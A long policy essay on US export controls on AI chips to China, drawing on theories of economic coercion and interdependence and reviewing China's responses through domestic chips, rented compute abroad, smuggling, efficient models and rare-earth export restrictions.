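The same former congressman makes a better argument from experience. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. Unlike satellite buyers, buyers of the fastest AI chips have few alternatives for now, so the comparison is more a warning that the controls may stop working over time than evidence that they fail today.

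Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three will probably become law. The ban on Blackwell sales would then bind the president as well as Nvidia, and for at least 18 months he could not offer China those chips in exchange for anything.

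## When control over supply gives bargaining power

Whether the president would lose anything by banning Blackwell sales depends on what China would have given up to get the chips. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of bargain since the 1940s, mostly in oil, grain, loans and banking. Their work suggests that a supplier can dominate a market and still gain little from its power to cut others off.

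### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade adds to a country's power in two ways. It brings in goods that make the country stronger, and it gives the country influence over partners who would suffer if the trade stopped. Any government can stop trade across its own border, so its influence depends on how hard it would be for the partner to replace that trade. Nazi Germany built such influence in eastern Europe by becoming the main customer of small countries that could not easily sell their crops elsewhere.

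With AI chips, Hirschman's two effects work against each other. Each accelerator that Nvidia sells to China gives Washington some influence, because China now has a supply it could lose, but the chip also makes China stronger.

Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard have tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners while the United States has less than its economic size would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their measure covers trade in general, so the United States could still have a very strong position in chips. But China could respond to a threat about chips by restricting trade in other goods.

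In *Power and Interdependence*, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed the idea in the 1970s that when two countries need each other, the one that needs the other less has the advantage. They also distinguished sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before a country has time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has tried the alternatives. A country is sensitive to a chip cut-off if its AI companies must postpone next quarter's training runs. It is vulnerable if those companies still have no comparable chips several years later, and this vulnerability gives a supplier lasting leverage.

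Keohane and Nye restated their argument in *The End of the Long American Century*, a 2025 essay that Kritik Bakış republished. They thought China's large trade surplus with the United States gave Washington considerable leverage, since China had more sales to lose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing interdependence*, China answered that year's American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which threatened to shut down the American car industry. A country can therefore depend less on its rival overall and still depend heavily on it for one material.

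### Hubs and the states that govern them

Keohane and Nye's bargaining argument mainly concerned pairs of countries. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) consider many countries trading through the same few intermediaries. Such networks tend to become more centralised as they grow, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes.

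Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use its control over a network hub. Under the "panopticon effect", the state collects information about everyone who uses the hub. Under the "chokepoint effect", it cuts some of them off. To do either, a state also needs suitable laws and agencies at home. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. With the internet, Washington could oblige American companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries out of the network.

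American control over chips fits this account well. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington authority over factories in Taiwan, and BIS has the staff and procedures to use it. The legal dispute over rented computing power reflects the kind of institutional gap that Farrell and Newman found with the internet. The monthly reports BIS now requires on some chip exports give it a modest version of what they call the panopticon effect.

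However, losing access to TSMC hurts more slowly than expulsion from SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT's messaging service every day, but a chip works for years after it leaves TSMC's factory. Cloud services and models accessed over the internet are closer to SWIFT because customers need continued access to the provider, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Farrell and Newman also exclude commodities with many suppliers from their theory, and they expect networks to resist change only in the short to medium term. The theory would no longer apply to chips if several countries learned to make comparable accelerators.

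### Why threats work better against friends

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat or act by one state to disrupt economic exchange with another unless the target meets a stated political demand. He begins with two cases whose outcomes were the opposite of what most theories would predict.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions that cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product. All of Iraq's major trading partners cooperated, but it surrendered no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and demanded that it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor agreed to a freeze. The pressure on Israel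 produced the larger concession even though it was far weaker, with no other country taking part and no threat of force.

Drezner argues that a target looks ahead to its next dispute with the same opponent. If it gives way to a rival, it hands over something the rival may later use against it and gains a reputation for giving way. An ally expects fewer such disputes, so it can judge the demand more on its immediate costs and benefits. Expecting conflict also makes the state issuing the threats keener to use them. Governments therefore threaten rivals most often but gain the least from doing so, which is the paradox in Drezner's title.

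The model also accounts for the difference between what each side would lose in a stalemate. Where the target would lose far more than the sender, Drezner predicts significant concessions from a friend and moderate ones from a rival. Where the difference is small, he predicts that a rival will concede little and that a government will not threaten a friend. Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) reports statistical tests that strongly support these predictions. The theory treats each government as a single rational actor. The book chapter *A model of economic coercion* explains that the theory uses alliance ties as a stand-in for how much conflict two states expect.

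China expects more disputes with the United States, so on this model Washington could hope for moderate concessions at best, and only while a cut-off would hurt China much more than it would hurt American companies. Restraint in AI is also especially hard to ask of a rival, because a government that believes AI will decide future contests would be giving up the asset it expects to need in them.

American allies should be easier to influence than rivals. But an ally that is threatened repeatedly has reason to expect more threats, and may start to weigh its choices as a rival would. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) already advises American partners to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control.

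Drezner also discusses an older argument about politics inside the target country. An embargo hurts exporters and importers, but it helps domestic firms that make substitutes for the missing goods. A chip embargo would give local chipmakers a protected market and a reason to oppose any deal that let foreign chips back in. Drezner suspects that these pressures often cancel out across many cases. They may matter more when the government already wants a domestic industry, as China's does.

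### Denial and coercion

A government can restrict trade without wanting a concession. Drezner's lecture slides, available from MIT, list deterrence, coercion and denial as separate purposes of sanctions. Denial aims to keep a rival from having something useful. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Unlike coercion, which succeeds only if the rival's leaders change a decision, denial succeeds if the rival ends up weaker than it would otherwise have been, whatever they decide.

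A supplier that uses a restriction to coerce must offer to lift it once the target complies, while one that uses it for denial must keep it whatever the target does, because lifting it would give away the benefit. A government therefore cannot bargain with a control that it intends to be permanent. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first China rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States needed to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. China could not have satisfied that aim with any concession on AI policy.

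A government could withhold the newest chips indefinitely while still bargaining with older ones. The Trump administration did roughly this when it licensed the H200 but not Blackwell. However, the published conditions for the H200 don't include any change to the Chinese government's AI policy.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that chip controls drifted from security towards commercial bargaining because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. When the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not address the weapons risks that had justified the rule. In Gupta and Reddie's view, the administration then had no obligation to show that selling the H200 was safe. A clearer definition would probably not have stopped a president determined to sell, but it would have made the risks of selling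 easier to see. It would also have helped China, which cannot meet a US demand until Washington decides what that demand is.

### A simple test of leverage

A small calculation brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for China.

Suppose that a cut-off would cost the target a loss of L each year for the t years it needs to find a substitute. If the target refuses the supplier's demand, the chance of a cut-off is p, so its expected loss is p × L × t. If it complies, it pays the cost of the concession, C, but the supplier may cut it off anyway. Calling the chance of that q, its total expected cost is C + q × L × t. Complying is cheaper when

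C < (p − q) × L × t.

If L is 10, t is 4, p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, the target will accept any concession that costs it less than 28. L and C must be in the same units, such as billions of dollars.

| Situation | p | q | L | t | Limit on the concession's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 28 |
| Unreliable promise | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Faster substitution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
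| Both of these | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Less believable threat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Ban regardless of conduct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

A state loses leverage if its promise is unreliable, even if its threat is entirely believable. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, lists a credible commitment to lift sanctions after compliance as one of the three main conditions for their success. Washington reversed course on the H20 and cabinet members disagreed publicly about chip policy, so a Chinese official could reasonably put q well above 0.1.

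A statutory ban is the extreme case. The target is certain to be cut off if it refuses a demand, but it is also cut off if it complies, so it has no reason to comply. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would have this effect while in force. Supporters can accept this if they want to deny the target chips rather than bargain over them.

The period t is hard to protect because using leverage encourages the target to look for substitutes. Nye (2019) recalls that when President Nixon restricted soybean exports in the 1970s to hold down domestic prices, Brazilian growers expanded and became strong competitors of American farmers. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan lent money to an Australian mining company to develop another source. The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026) reports that one in three European firms that answered a survey by the European Union's chamber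 of commerce in China was looking to move its sourcing elsewhere in response to China's wider controls in 2025.

The time a target needs to find a substitute, t, varies greatly between products. Farmers can plant soybeans in a season, but nobody outside the Netherlands yet sells an EUV machine. The target can start looking for a substitute at the first warning. Iacoviello finds that gradual escalation gave targets time to adapt, in cases from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If a target needs four years to find a substitute and starts two years before the supplier makes its demand, the supplier can threaten only two years of losses. The American chip controls have tightened in steps since 2022, and judging how far China has used that time requires evidence about its chip industry.

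The supplier's own losses affect p. A cut-off costs Nvidia revenue, so the company lobbies against it, and the target may also retaliate. The lobbying and the risk of retaliation both give the target reason to doubt that the supplier will carry out the threat. Drezner traces a respectable counterargument to the political scientist David Baldwin and others: a government that accepts heavy losses shows that it is serious, whereas any government can make a gesture that does it little harm. The prospect of heavy losses makes a threat less believable beforehand, but a government that has already borne them may find that others believe its next threat.

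C should include the damage that a concession does to a state's later bargaining position, which is Drezner's point about future conflict. Suppose a concession has a direct cost of 15. A friend of the supplier's state that expects later damage of 2 faces a total cost of 17 and accepts under the starting case. A rival that expects damage of 20 faces a total of 35 and refuses. Their responses can differ in this way even if the supplier has the same market share and makes the same threat to both.

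The formula also simplifies the yearly loss, which changes over time and depends on what the buyer wants chips for. Because a buyer keeps its existing chips, its loss starts small and grows. If the loss rose steadily from zero to 10 over four years, the total would be 20, and the limit in the starting case would fall from 28 to 14. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's armed forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A state that mainly wants drones that recognise targets would lose little if it could not buy the fastest accelerators, while a state trying to match the best general-purpose models would lose much more. Chatham House adds that more efficient algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have, which reduces the loss for both.

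### Evidence from economic sanctions

No dataset of chip embargoes exists, so researchers have to rely on evidence about sanctions in general. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott built a database of 116 sanctions cases. Drezner calculates that more than 35 per cent of them succeeded even on the strictest definition, and that fewer than 30 per cent failed completely. The political scientist Robert Pape objected that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had credited sanctions with results that military force or something else had produced, and put the true success rate at about 5 per cent.

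Haiti shows how two careful people could reach such different totals of successful sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on Haiti's military rulers in the early 1990s, and they gave up power in 1994, but only when American negotiators told them that the 82nd Airborne Division was on its way. Someone who looked only at the sanctions and the result would record a success.

The newer Global Sanctions Data Base shows 35 per cent of objectives completely achieved, close to the older figure, according to The New York Times (2022). Two of its creators, Yoto Yotov and Constantinos Syropoulos, cautioned that judging objectives and outcomes is partly subjective. EXEL Magazine reports a range of 30 to 50 per cent from the same project.

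All of these figures may omit the most effective threats. Drezner argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so before they begin. The sanctions that governments impose therefore fall disproportionately on targets that have already decided to endure them. A separate database that includes threats shows a higher overall success rate, according to The New York Times. The United States made no public demand that China could have met to avoid the October 2022 chip controls, so it skipped the threat stage, when coercion seems to work best.

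Drezner's slides list five conditions for successful coercion: a well-defined demand, harm to the target's elite, support from international institutions, no third country willing to supply the target, and low expectations of future conflict. The chip controls do poorly on most of them. Washington has not stated what China would have to do. The Netherlands and other allies have helped, but there is no international mandate. Smugglers and foreign data centres have supplied Chinese customers, and the two governments expect to be rivals for decades. The controls probably do best at hurting the elite, since the Chinese state and the country's largest technology companies both want advanced AI.

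Even so, a success rate of 35 or 5 per cent is a poor forecast for chip controls. The databases record whether targets made political concessions, so a policy of denial can appear as a failure even when it does what its designers wanted. Control of chip supply is also much tighter than control of supply in most sanctions cases. Drezner cites trade theory suggesting that, for a uniform product with ready substitutes, only a coalition with more than half of the supply can influence the terms of trade. American chip designers alone have far more than that share.

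However, China is far larger than the usual target of sanctions and can do serious harm in return. A few years of delay might matter little in a territorial dispute but be decisive in AI, if people who expect rapid advances are right. Most sanctions take away trade the target already had, while a chip supplier could also offer the buyer more than it has now in exchange for accepting conditions, as governments have done with nuclear fuel.

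## How China has answered the chip controls

Chinese AI companies have dealt with the shortage of American chips by buying Chinese chips, renting foreign ones in other countries, obtaining smuggled ones, and designing models that need less computing. The Chinese government has meanwhile found materials of its own to withhold. Both responses reduce American leverage, because the companies are shortening the time China needs to find a substitute and the government is increasing the harm a cut-off would do to the United States.

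China still depends heavily on American-designed chips. In autumn 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the country had access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It forecast that this would rise to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent coming from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews.

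### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes the processors for its current generation. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent.

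Huawei could sell more chips than it can make. It expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and the price of its 950PR chip had reportedly risen by about 20 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). In September the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

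The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's production by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

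About two thirds of the Huawei chips that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depend on foreign supplies of it. Chinese firms collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM in 2028, it would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Two years of rapid growth in Chinese HBM production would do little more than replace the stockpile and the slower memory that Huawei relied on in 2026.

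SMIC is at a disadvantage because it cannot buy EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) figure that 26 per cent of SMIC's output of this class of chip is usable, against 90 per cent at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC needs about three and a half times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of working chips of a given size.

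Chinese chipmakers plan to overcome this by producing more chips. They aim to raise advanced output from under 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030, according to a Nikkei story summarised in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). They will need chipmaking machines to do so, and American Affairs (2026) argues that Chinese toolmaking has matured, with Huawei leading a network of thousands of affiliated companies. But Heffernan notes that nobody has deployed the lithography machine that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced in 2023, and Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese lithography machine until after 2030. These assessments could both be right, since a chip factory needs many other kinds of equipment, and progress in those alone would not move SMIC beyond its present generation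 of chips.

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by linking large numbers of them. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip systems by September 2026 and says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. A newer system connects 8,192 chips. Data travelling between distant chips in this system must cross shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows the system.

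Chinese chips have proved more useful for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It then optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend. In August another developer, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), used Chinese chips to offer a free model with a capacity of 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Čínská AI s novou výhodou*. That is about a fifth of the daily volume Huawei gives for all of China. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

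The state pays for much of this effort and guarantees it customers. In 2024 Chinese state banks put $47.5 billion into a new semiconductor fund, according to RANE's *China's Chip Advances Increase Beijing's Leverage in Talks With the U.S.* (2025). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network that pools computing from public and private data centres. RAND thinks the support helps overall but finds some of it wasteful, including the way chips are distributed among companies. It also describes a trade-off for developers between using scarce computing to build better models now and using it to become less vulnerable to sanctions later.

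Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed the sales. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred data centres from installing the H20. By November 2025 the government had told the largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Regulators have also told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic chips, and the government has in effect blocked imports of the H200.

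Rhodium Group identifies another incentive for this policy. If Washington allows better chips into China whenever Huawei catches up with the old ones, supporting Huawei also improves what China can buy from Nvidia. The policy burdens Chinese developers, whose software mostly runs on Nvidia's tools and who would have liked to buy the H200.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing has moved more money towards domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 but is considering moving up to half of it, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba plans to shift spending to its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance to its own designs. But Chinese factories cannot fill all these orders, so Tencent expects to spend less on AI in 2027 than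 in 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

### Computing power rented abroad

Renting had given Chinese companies more computing power than Huawei could make in a year. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, and a third (about 1.2 million H100-equivalents) of what was suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters than domestic ones. Most of the foreign capacity that researchers can link to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

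These estimates are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing made up more than a third of all Chinese computing, but it lowered that figure after building a new model. IFP puts the share at nearly a quarter. IFP had also expected rented computing to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, so the rule threatens future growth as well as existing capacity.

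Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, probably has the most to lose. It rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026). A person familiar with its operations said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

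Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, says the White House has stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded. If the White House is right, one of China's strongest models of 2026 is partly a product of American hardware, and its quality is little evidence of what Chinese chips can do.

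ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing power. In its model, each tenth of the rented capacity that the rule removes adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to remove somewhat more than half of that capacity. It could remove less if BIS approves many licences or interprets the exception for recommender systems generously. One operator of Johor data centres gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which uses a great deal of computing to recommend videos.

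Early signs point to a real loss. The Financial Times reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Before the rule, Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. BIS had also returned, without a decision, applications for 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centres in South-East Asia.

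Large companies can absorb the loss more easily than small ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they get domestic chips first. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need to release new models regularly to attract investment. Even if the average delay is a few months, it could be much longer at some of the laboratories that have done most to keep China near the frontier.

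### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the two separate calculations that the estimate combines. One starts from chips that left the legal trade and gives about 530,000, while the other starts from sales inside China and gives about 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both rely on journalists' investigations and on guesses about how much smuggling remains hidden. The estimate for 2025 alone is about 480,000, three times the estimate for 2024.

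Publicly alleged smuggling cases account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over servers worth $2.5 billion. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace $510 million worth of the servers to China, though they appear to believe that most of them went there. Megaspeed is also under criminal investigation. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

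More recent evidence of scarcity comes from prices. In early December 2026, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost about 22 million yuan ($3 million) in China and $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to South China Morning Post reporting summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). A year earlier, the same server cost about 4 million yuan in China. The latest price comes from only three resellers, and growing demand could explain part of the increase. But buyers would be unlikely to pay two and a half to four times the American price if Huawei offered an equivalent.

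### Models that need less computing

Scarcity has also given Chinese developers a strong reason to economise. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that limited computing power and capital were among the reasons China's AI industry concentrates on efficient models and wide adoption.

One technique is to use only part of a model at a time. DeepSeek's V4 has up to 1 trillion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token it produces, so it needs roughly one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic that using all of them would take. The system must still keep all the parameters in memory, which is what Huawei lacks most. Z.ai reports a similar gain, saying that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion.

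Another method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. This lets them skip some of the costly work of discovering how to produce good answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot says that architectural changes explain the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

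*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's estimate that a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. American companies have since become better at blocking distillation. Chan told VOA that this should affect updates to existing models first, while the loss of rented chips should hurt the large training runs behind new flagship models.

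Efficiency alone cannot close the gap because American companies can use the same methods, many of which Chinese developers publish. A technique that halves the cost of building a model lets both countries build a better one for the old price. Efficiency helps China most with fixed tasks, such as running a factory or writing ordinary software.

### Rare earths as counter-leverage

China's strongest reply uses its own chokepoint, the supply of rare earths. Manufacturers need these 17 metallic elements for magnets, electric motors, radar and many electronic products. China mines nearly 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes about 90 per cent, according to The Independent's *China's rare earth export delay offers US a chance*.

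Beijing first tried the approach with other minerals. In December 2024, after President Biden widened the restrictions on chip technology, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and weapons.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The immediate cause was President Trump's new tariffs, but chips became part of the dispute days later, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. After BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, China held back licences for rare earths and magnets, threatening production lines around the world.

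In July Washington allowed H20 sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that this was part of an exchange for magnets, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. Rhodium Group treats the reversal as an implicit admission that China's pressure had worked. That is plausible, but Nvidia was also lobbying for the reversal, and nobody outside the administration can say how much each contributed.

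On 9 October 2025 China went much further. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) describes six announcements that added five more rare earths to China's export controls and extended Chinese law to goods made abroad. From 1 December, certain foreign-made items would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, so $10 worth could have brought a $10,000 component under the rule. Other provisions covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology and companies at least half owned by a firm on China's restricted lists.

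China copied the structure of the American controls. Its provision on technology resembles the foreign direct product rule, and its ownership test resembles the one BIS had adopted ten days earlier to cover affiliates of companies on the Entity List. China's commerce ministry also promised closer scrutiny of exports connected to advanced chips and to AI with possible military uses. It could therefore have delayed or refused materials for makers of chips and chipmaking machines, including those outside the United States.

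Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi Jinping then agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The two governments put the following measures on hold, in most cases for a year:

| | Suspended | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| China | The October 2025 controls; the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials; stricter reviews of graphite exports | The April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths; ordinary licensing of other minerals; the ban on exports to the US military |
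| United States | The threatened 100 per cent tariff; the extension of the Entity List to affiliates; certain port fees | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |

Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) adds that the deal provided for general licences so American users and their suppliers could receive gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite without seeking permission for each shipment. Suspending the affiliates rule is the clearest American concession on technology, because BIS had presented the rule as a security measure.

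The truce rested partly on an unwritten understanding that Washington would add no new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Both sides had grievances about it, and American officials complained that rare-earth magnets arrived more slowly and in smaller quantities than they had expected. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.

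A week later BIS issued its rule on rented computing. China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule violated the leaders' understandings and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

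China did not immediately cut off minerals. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, which gave Beijing another reason to retaliate. By keeping the extensions short, China has kept the threat of a ban without yet taking the losses a ban would bring. The BIS deadline for existing data-centre operators, 17 February 2027, falls shortly after both suspensions expire.

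China's leverage over rare earths can weaken as other countries develop their own supply, just as American leverage over chips can. The Pentagon has agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American producer, and has guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But new mines and processing plants take years to build, and until they open, China can still do harm by restricting exports.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

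Supporters of the controls point first to the shortage of computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 (more than Epoch AI expects) and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output would still have fallen from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia was improving its chips and expanding production. The prices of smuggled servers and warnings from Chinese executives also suggest that the controls are limiting China's access to chips.

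China trails the United States by much less in model performance than in computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. On Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464 in March 2026, which means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. These votes may understate the difference on harder work. A joint American and British assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

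A six-month lag after four years of controls is not obviously a success. Chinese models might have caught up without the controls, or they might have been six months behind anyway for other reasons, such as having less money. Anthropic argues that computing power is what limits Chinese laboratories, and that an American lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington stops both the evasion of controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would benefit from the policy, but its claim is consistent with IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead without distillation.

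IFP's numbers also give a rough estimate of how much the rental rule could add to the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, a 13-month lead is a little over three months per doubling. If China lost a third of its training compute, the American advantage would grow from 16 times to 24 times. That is slightly more than half a doubling, or about two extra months. This is much less than ChinaTalk's six-month delay in computing power, because a delay in computing power does not cause an equal delay in capability.

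Critics of the controls point to the growth of China's own chip industry. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. The investment bank UBS thinks they could supply nearly 90 per cent in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Money that would have gone to Nvidia now pays for Huawei's next generation of chips, and developers such as DeepSeek help Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

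Market shares can exaggerate this progress, though. Huawei's share rises when Nvidia leaves, even if Huawei makes no additional chips. The figures also capture little of the trade in chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy on the grey market. Chinese chipmakers could hold 90 per cent of their home market in 2028 while their customers still have far less computing power than they want.

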